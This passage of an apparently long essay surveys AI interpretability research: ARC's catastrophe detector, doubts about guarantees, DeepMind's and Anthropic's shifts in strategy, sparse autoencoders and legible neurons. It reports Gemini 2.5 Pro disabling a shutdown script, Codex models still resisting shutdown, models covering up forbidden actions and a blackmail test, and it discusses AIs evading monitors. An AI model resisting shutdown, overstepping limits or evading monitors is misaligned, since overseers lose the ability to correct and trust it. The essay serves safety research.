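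ARC accepts that its plan needs a precise function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function could be slow and impractical, but it has to exist. As a starting point, ARC suggests a "catastrophe detector" made from several AI systems that investigate whether an output is dangerous. Because the detector is a program, how often it would report a catastrophe is precisely defined. But a more intelligent model might fool the detector, and then even a perfect estimate of how often it reports a catastrophe would leave out the ones it missed. ARC hopes to deal with this partly by checking whether outputs look good for the right reasons.

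The inputs need a definition too. Gross and colleagues gave every list the same weight, and Wu and colleagues used a bell-shaped distribution, but no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot next year. Developers have only a large collection of past examples. ARC plans to search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe while training the model to be less likely to cause one. This would give some protection against unusual requests.

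These gaps are the main difference from the guarantees that HRAD's researchers sought. Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates could help explain why a system does what its developers want, but only after someone had stated the problem exactly, as Soares and Fallenstein also called for. HRAD's researchers worked on such a statement for years and did not complete it.

HRAD is meant to provide, among other things, good grounds for confidence before the first dangerous use, and a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still provide much of that. The estimate would also account for subsystems that work against the rest of the system, even if nobody had identified them, as long as the detector recognized the damage they could do. But developers would not learn from it what the system was optimizing, and they would need a new estimate after each round of training or whenever the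 system modified itself.

ARC also intends to train models directly against its estimates, so Yudkowsky's objection to training against a detector applies. The training would push the network towards any kind of catastrophe that the estimator overlooked. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate throughout training, with an explanation that changes as the network does. So far it has shown that estimates can guide the training of very small networks, which had no dangerous behaviour for the estimator to miss.

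## The case that guarantees are out of reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and supporters of full reverse-engineering both hope for an explanation that leaves out nothing important to safety. Many researchers doubt that anyone will produce one for a large model in time, but they disagree about what to do instead. Pragmatists would make the most of partial knowledge. Stronger sceptics think the programme is misdirected and other methods would do more for safety.

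These doubts range from the claim that no one has fully explained a large network yet, to the claim that doing so would cost too much or take too long, to the claim that it is impossible in principle. Years of failure are good evidence that a goal is difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. But a goal that people could reach in fifty years may be of no use if dangerous AI arrives in five.

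### Why looking inside may not be reliable

Neel Nanda used to accept a common argument for interpretability. A clever deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear, but it would find it much harder to fake the computations behind its words, so people have to look inside to find out whether it is deceptive. In 2025 Nanda rejected this argument. He agreed that an AI's outputs can mislead, but thought that people were holding interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. His own argument goes roughly like this:

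1. A reliable check for deception must be able to clear honest models as well as catch some deceptive ones.
2. To clear a model, researchers would have to show that they had missed nothing important anywhere in the network.
3. Their tools do miss things, and they have no independent record of what the network is doing that would tell them how much.
4. Human researchers working along current lines are unlikely to overcome these problems.
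5. So interpretability is unlikely to provide a highly reliable check on superintelligent AI.

Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He did not expect interpretability or black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, to reach that standard. Networks seem to contain some clean structure along with many special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he was not sure. He also thought that an AI might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool could not read them.

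There is good evidence that researchers struggle to tell how much they understand. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness and can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. For example, if researchers check 10,000 neurons for a link to deception, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in a thousand, about ten neurons will pass even if none is linked to deception.

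Méloux and colleagues think the field can improve if researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, compare it with serious alternatives and report how uncertain it is. This would expose many false explanations, but it would not by itself reveal a mechanism that no one had thought to look for.

The weakest part of Nanda's argument is its forecast about future research, and he said he was not very confident in it. A change in how developers train models could make them easier to read, and he did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. The demand that researchers miss nothing may also be too strict for some questions, since they can sometimes calculate a limit on what the unexplained parts of a network could do. Nanda therefore claims that no one has achieved high reliability and that people probably won't achieve it in time, not that it is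 impossible. Wiblin similarly described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead" when introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda.

Nanda still wanted people to do interpretability research, because an unreliable detector can improve safety if it fails in different cases from the other detectors. Suppose that one monitor reads a model's written reasoning and misses 10% of dangerous actions, while another reads its activations and misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

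0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

If the second monitor catches nothing the first misses, the share stays at 10%. An AI trying to avoid detection may look for actions that escape both, so developers can't assume the lower figure.

A monitor also has to use little compute, because it runs every time people use the model. A simple classifier that reads activations meets this requirement, and it can trigger a slower, more accurate check when it detects something suspicious. Researchers can also use interpretability to form hypotheses about why a model did something strange. They can then test those hypotheses in other ways, so they don't have to trust the tool that produced them.

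### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The seven included Callum McDougall, who had set the sorting-network puzzle. The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

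The team used this approach to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was given a set of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any tools that read its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

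In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team argues for the change on these grounds:

1. Near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. The available tools leave large errors, networks compensate when researchers remove a part, and models now work through long tasks with many steps, which gives researchers much more to explain.
2. Partial understanding has already been useful, for instance in investigating the causes of worrying behaviour.
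3. AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so work that pays off in that time is especially valuable.
4. Researchers easily mistake an interesting result for progress unless an objective task corrects them.
5. So an additional researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on safety-relevant tasks than by trying to explain a whole network.

The fourth point comes from the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It measured how much accuracy this rewriting lost for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but no one knew what a smaller error meant as long as it was not zero. The researchers learned more by trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The results were often disappointing, and the team decided to put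 less work into the method.

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail against an AI that deceives people more subtly. The argument also depends on the first dangerous systems being fairly similar to current language models. The team expects this if AGI arrives soon, but accepts that someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to favour basic science.

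The team says that no one has achieved full reverse-engineering and that pursuing it is a poor use of most additional researchers' time, though it "can't rule out" success with more time and investment. Asked whether it is simply giving up, the team answers "Maybe?", explaining that it has abandoned the old goal but thinks safety does not depend on it.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at different levels of abstraction.

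Black-box monitoring may be getting less effective because models do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehave, for instance when they try to cover up forbidden actions. And it wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, since efforts to make models behave well often work only in narrow situations.

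Nanda's team at DeepMind emphasised its disappointment with the ambitious research, while Lindsey emphasises that developers need interpretability for urgent work on existing models. Lindsey's argument is about priorities and would hold even if full understanding were possible. It also changes the comparison Nanda made in 2025, when he thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to make early advanced AI safer. If written reasoning becomes less informative, tools that read activations become more valuable by comparison, even if they become no more reliable.

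### Judging research by its short-term results

The change of approach worries some people who want to understand how networks work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes between learning something true about a model and improving a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. A method can do either without the other. Pragmatists compare the results of studying activations with those of simpler methods that skip this extra work. Yogesh fears that only research that beats the simpler methods will survive, whether or not it teaches anyone how the model works.

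One of Yogesh's examples is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warned that they could not tell which part of an activation had led to which part of a description, and that the description might include things not in the activation. A safety team might find the technique useful, but Yogesh denies that it provides a mechanistic explanation. It could even fail as a monitor, by describing thoughts the model never had.

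Nanda's team gives a partial answer in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which allows a proxy task to be a test of understanding. For example, researchers might predict what will happen when they change a particular activation, or try to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. The team also wants some people to keep doing curiosity-driven research, and its members disagree about how many. But it recommends checking for progress after a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and dropping a project that repeatedly fails to produce anything testable.

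This rule would stop many bad projects early, but it could also stop a good one that needs years of preparation. Some explanations may be useful only when they are nearly complete, such as those meant to rule out hidden deception. In such cases, short tests will keep favouring methods that never produce a nearly complete explanation. Nanda's team replies that most long-term progress breaks down into shorter steps, and that persistence is easy compared with knowing which ideas deserve it. Neither side has conclusive evidence of how often short tests would reject an approach that would eventually have worked.

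The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin on the team's essay, apparently Richard Ngo, also complained that much of AI safety research no longer even aims to solve the main problem. He thought some of it mostly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and he feared that pragmatic interpretability, which he considered more principled, could drift the same way. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it worked, would let people know in advance that it had worked. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical field that includes HRAD, were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

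Rohin Shah answered that most progress comes from incremental improvements. He thought that monitoring models' written reasoning, restricting what untrusted AI can do, and interpreting how models reason could each make the difference between a catastrophe and a good outcome. But he conceded that people might not be able to tell beforehand that such methods had solved the problem. Ngo said that relying on them meant "getting lucky", and that such work could also do harm. Shah replied that almost anything could do harm, including basic science, but that he expected the incremental work to reduce risk substantially on the whole. He also argued that if humanity's chances are neither very good nor hopeless, many ordinary improvements should raise them.

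Ngo and Shah disagree about the goal that motivated HRAD, which was to have good grounds for confidence before anyone ran a dangerous system. Ngo still wants those grounds, while Shah is willing to do without them if the risk falls far enough. If Shah is right, pragmatic interpretability could be very valuable but still not be a substitute for transparency by design, because it would make a good outcome more likely without letting developers know that they had secured one.

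Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field set this aside to pursue results that were easier to measure.

In 2025 it was too early to say that the field had abandoned understanding. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These figures are rough and predate Anthropic's announcement of its new priorities.

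### A list of features is not a safety check

Pragmatists want to redirect interpretability, but some critics doubt that it was ever a good way to make AI safe. Nanda had once listed 20 ways in which it might help. Ségerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejected most of them. His main target was "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. He objected as follows:

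1. To use the list, researchers would have to tell dangerous features from harmless ones.
2. Danger depends on how features combine and on the model's surroundings, so a single feature is usually neither dangerous nor harmless.
3. So even a complete list would not show whether the model was safe.

A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that warns people about guns. Ségerie added that no one had clearly defined what a feature is, and that checking every combination of neurons would take an impossible amount of computation.

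This objection is strong against a bare list of features but weaker against full reverse-engineering, which is supposed to explain how features work together. Ségerie thought Chris Olah's plan only replaced a list of features with a list of circuits. That complaint would be fair if researchers meant to approve circuits one at a time, but an account of how a model chooses its actions would have to connect the circuits.

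Ségerie also describes a system that looks up recipes in a book and follows them. Even a perfect account of the network would not reveal what the system was going to cook, because the recipes are outside the network. This limit is no reason to prefer a transparent design, because the developers of a transparent AI that followed the same book would also have to read it.

Ségerie also argued more broadly that for almost any safety goal, some other method works better. For example, researchers noticed from ordinary measurements that models can gain an ability suddenly during training, and only afterwards found the mechanism. He expected that if a company discovered deception in a language model, it would do so mainly by prompting the model. He also doubted that a finished explanation would be useful. He argued that readable code that could do everything GPT-4 does might help people build more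 dangerous AI, while a map showing that a model can hack computers would add little to a test of its hacking. He put the field at level 2 on Hubinger's eight-level scale, where only the top two levels deal with deceptive models.

Some later events support him. DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading and changing text, and Christopher Potts had no safety success story for interpretability in August 2025. But Anthropic's researchers have since changed a model's activations to make it less aware that it was being tested, and that awareness is hard to fix with better test questions. The case for relying on other methods also weakens if models reveal less of their reasoning in writing.

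Ségerie later became more optimistic about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model through its activations, though he still thought other research deserved priority. He had argued that a list of features cannot establish safety even in principle, but the rest of his argument was mostly that interpretability offers too little for the effort it takes, compared with the alternatives.

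### Can the parts explain the whole?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and they blame "a flawed foundational assumption". Their argument is about complex systems:

1. A large network's behaviour arises from interactions among an enormous number of parts.
2. People generally can't understand systems of this kind by reducing them to their parts.
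3. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do exactly that.
4. So it is the wrong way to understand large networks.

Weather is one such system. Forecasters work with pressure, temperature and wind, and would learn very little by following individual air molecules. If networks are similar, more time and money would not make the programme succeed. This argument comes closer than the pragmatists' to saying that the goal is impossible in principle, but it applies to only one route to understanding. People might still understand networks by studying larger patterns.

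The comparison may be wrong, because not all complex systems are like the weather. The heart is part of a complex organism, yet people can explain how it pumps blood by describing its chambers and valves. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook agree that explaining an AI system bit by bit fails to show how it works as a whole. But they conclude that researchers should look for its functional organisation, using life scientists' coordinated strategies for discovering mechanisms. This is a good reply to the claim that complexity rules out mechanistic explanation, but it does not answer Nanda's doubts about reliability.

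Some critics make a more general argument from "computational irreducibility". A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. If an AI that interacts with the world is irreducible, as it might be, the best way to predict its behaviour would be to run it in exactly the situation it will face.

Even if that is true, some guarantees are still possible. A program might use an irreducible calculation to choose a motor's speed, then reduce any speed above 10 to 10 in its last line. No one could predict the speed without running the program, but anyone who read the last line would know that the speed could never exceed 10. Safety often depends on limits like this one. A designer can add such a line on purpose, whereas someone reading a trained network has to hope that training produced an equivalent.

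Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the name Explanatory View Hypothesis to the opposite of Hendrycks and Hiscott's assumption. The hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The sorting and modular-addition networks fit it well, since researchers found a method in each that accounts for most of what the network does. ARC's only partial success with a network of just 432 parameters suggests that the hypothesis may not hold for everything a network does. Cammarata, who considers most neurons legible, argues that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If so, the parts are clearer than many sceptics assumed, but researchers would still have to show how billions of understandable parts produce a model's behaviour.

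## Whether trained networks divide into parts that people can understand

Researchers have to identify a network's parts before they can explain it part by part. No one assigns separate functions to a network's neurons, as engineers do with a laptop's components. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in real models respond to a single feature, but they thought such neurons were rare in large language models.

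For several years, most researchers in the field concluded that people would need a second network to extract understandable parts from a trained one. More recently, some researchers have argued that people can understand the neurons themselves if they look at them in the right way. A group at OpenAI has instead trained networks under a constraint that keeps their parts simple.

### How one number can hold two features

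Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks do this. In one of their simplest cases, a network has to store two features in a single number and then recover both. Call the features x₁ and x₂. Each is usually zero, and otherwise lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The network can store them as a difference:

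- Stored number: h = x₁ − x₂
- Recovered x₁ = max(0, h)
- Recovered x₂ = max(0, −h)

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both inputs. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the network again recovers both. But if x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

The network could instead use the whole number for x₁ and always guess 0 for x₂. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and that all its active values are equally likely. The average squared errors are then:

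- Sharing the number: p²/3
- Dropping x₂: p/3

If each feature is active 5% of the time, sharing makes the error 20 times smaller. The advantage disappears when features are active most of the time. If both are always active, sharing gives an error of 1/3, while a network that stores only x₁ and outputs the average value for x₂ has an error of 1/12.

Larger networks have more elaborate ways to share space among features. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two numbers in which to store five equally important features that were rarely active, it arranged them like the corners of a regular pentagon, so each overlapped somewhat with the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the overlaps can be much smaller. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far results from such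 simple networks apply to real ones.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term "superposition" for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons by putting x₁ + x₂ in one and x₁ − x₂ in the other. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the network would have no more features than dimensions, and simple algebra would separate the features perfectly.

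### Extracting features with a second network

Sparse autoencoders became the main tool for separating features. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x from the model, works out a strength for every feature in its learned list, and uses these strengths to rebuild x. In the original version, the steps are:

- Feature strengths: f = max(0, E(x − b) + c)
- Rebuilt activations: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …
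- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Training sets the table E, the offsets b and c, and a direction d of length 1 for each feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of features, with a strength λ that researchers choose. Many later versions limit the number of active features directly.

A good autoencoder applied to the number h above would learn one feature for positive values and one for negative values. It would recover x₁ and x₂ when only one was active, but not when both were, because h is 0.3 whether x₁ and x₂ are 0.3 and 0 or 0.8 and 0.5.

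In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, and reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and errors in computer code.

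This was strong evidence that a large model contains meaningful directions that people can find and use. But the list of features was far from complete. The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. The rebuilt activations also left up to 35% of the variation in the originals unexplained.

### What the extracted features miss

The unexplained part strongly affects the model's performance. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time typically reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with 1% to 10%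 of the computation. Those losses came from inserting one autoencoder at one layer, and a researcher tracing a circuit would need several.

Bushnaq thought the usual way of reporting the error hid this. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because a language model's last improvements are the hardest to achieve. An autoencoder could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Gao agreed with measuring the damage in computation, while Nanda agreed in principle but noted that the conversion is hard to do accurately.

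The penalty on feature use can also distort the features. Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" and "is a snake" as two directions at right angles, and that both are present at strength 1 on the word "snake". An autoencoder that uses both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two would need a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore does better if its "starts with S" feature does not activate on "snake", an effect researchers call absorption. Someone relying on the feature's label would wrongly expect it to activate on every word beginning with S.

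The list of features an autoencoder finds also depends on the training run. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. About 30% of the features were shared between runs, so researchers can't treat one autoencoder's list as the definitive list of the model's features. The features that weren't shared may still be real, because each run could find a different subset of what is in the model.

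Méloux and colleagues warn that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, can seem to explain even an untrained network. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence on its own that training produced a meaningful part. Changing the feature and observing how the model responds, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, gives better evidence.

Even features with nearly identical labels can do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that answers "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Two of the active features respond to text about green and raise the scores of green-related words. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second doesn't change it. The second feature connects to later features for the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that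 feature, the model gave the code for blue.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could pick out the effective feature from groups of three to five similar-looking features. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the standard description, which is the text that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promoted and the later features it was connected to, but this is still much closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The problem could also affect safety work. Of several features related to desperation, only one made a Claude model resort to blackmail in a test when the researchers strengthened it.

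In one of the practical tests that disappointed Google DeepMind's team, published in March 2025, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. Classifiers using a few autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had lost useful information.

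This is a serious failure, because a meaningful feature should be good at recognising a concept in new settings. The features may still be useful, since an autoencoder can find concepts that no one had thought of, whereas a linear probe needs someone to know what to look for and supply labelled examples. But a method that loses this much information cannot support a claim that nothing dangerous is present.

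### The claim that neurons are already legible

Cammarata argues that researchers looked for hidden features because they had misread the neurons. He calls this view a working hypothesis, and he helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in whether people can understand trained networks.

The most famous muddled neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape common to both. Another classic example was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination and that he never saw a second circuit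 like it.

He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that later researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition, by contrast, would make a network with too few neurons combine unrelated concepts.

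Many of the apparently unrelated responses of neurons make sense in light of how they developed during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

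For current language models, he gives preliminary figures from audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audits count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since each can have a different job. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By comparison, in 2023 Anthropic's researchers gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

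Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures for the share of neurons with one job depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to people around him and to his supporters' hats, which could be counted as one job or several.

### Measuring what neurons do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each word fragment. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero each time the model ran, its loss rose by 2.9%. Most of what a neuron contributes therefore seems to come from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

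AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison was with random text.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
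- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to the whole Rocky Mountain region. The simulation test is stronger, because the description has to take the neuron's place inside the working model. This is close to one of the strict tests Gao proposed. However, Tigges and colleagues applied it to neurons at their most active, which leaves out weak activations and the rest of the network.

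Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. Their task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They scored Llama 3.1 8B by how far it preferred the right form of the verb to the wrong one, then kept only a chosen circuit and replaced everything else with its average activation. Their measure of faithfulness is

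faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole model's score − baseline)

where the baseline is the score with everything replaced by averages. If the baseline is 1, the whole model scores 5 and the circuit scores 4.6, then faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest. In this test, which they call completeness, the ideal result is 0, because a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that could do the job.

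About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used each block's output, which mixes the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues read the activations before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron matters.

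They then traced how Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made it name the capital of another state. Changing one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. These results agree with earlier work by Anthropic, which is encouraging because that work used learned features and a different model. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the example gives little evidence about whether people can understand the other 234.

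*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in connection with a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides further support. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two unrelated topics, the Gospel writer John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but in each case it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

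The same researchers tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is a better record than autoencoder features had in DeepMind's tests, because using neurons requires no extra training and loses no information.

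### What legible neurons leave unexplained

Critics replied to Cammarata's essay before Goodfire published its technical paper. Christopher Potts told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a summary by the website Newsroom America. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

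The November measurements partly address Potts's objection, since there is now some evidence rather than only a hunch, but they do less to address the rest of it. Hilton's figure depends on how one measures understanding, but his colleagues still have not fully explained an AlgZoo network with 432 parameters, which is a reason to take the figure seriously. Even a label for every neuron would not explain what the neurons do in combination.

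The unexplained part is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of them are not understood, that leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and a rare but dangerous mechanism could need far fewer. Short descriptions may also leave out unusual behaviour of neurons that people think they understand. For example, Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

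inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions whether networks become easier to read as they grow. This group repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

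| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed for each word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Both trends can be true. A smaller share suggests that each neuron is more specialised, as Cammarata claims. But explaining a whole computation means accounting for all the neurons involved, and no person can follow 286,000 neurons for every word fragment.

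The same group found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always active, and Tigges and colleagues had not removed any of its neurons. When those are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in Goodfire's test. A more efficient way of choosing which neurons to keep reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent specialisation came from the component that decides which expert receives each word fragment. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire tested.

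testingthewaters raises a different concern, which is whether the findings hold for unusual text. Interpretability is most valuable where a model might do something nobody expects, so this commenter wants to see neurons tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that the model has to learn while reading. A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by simply reading the prompt.

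Superposition may also remain elsewhere in the network. Each block of neurons in a transformer adds its results to a running total, which later blocks read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained models compress features in this running total but not in the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still need a way to separate the features in the running total.

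Those connections are the biggest gap in the case for neurons. Arora and colleagues tried to keep only the important connections among the 1,000 most important neurons, but they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group the neurons.

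### Training a network to have fewer connections

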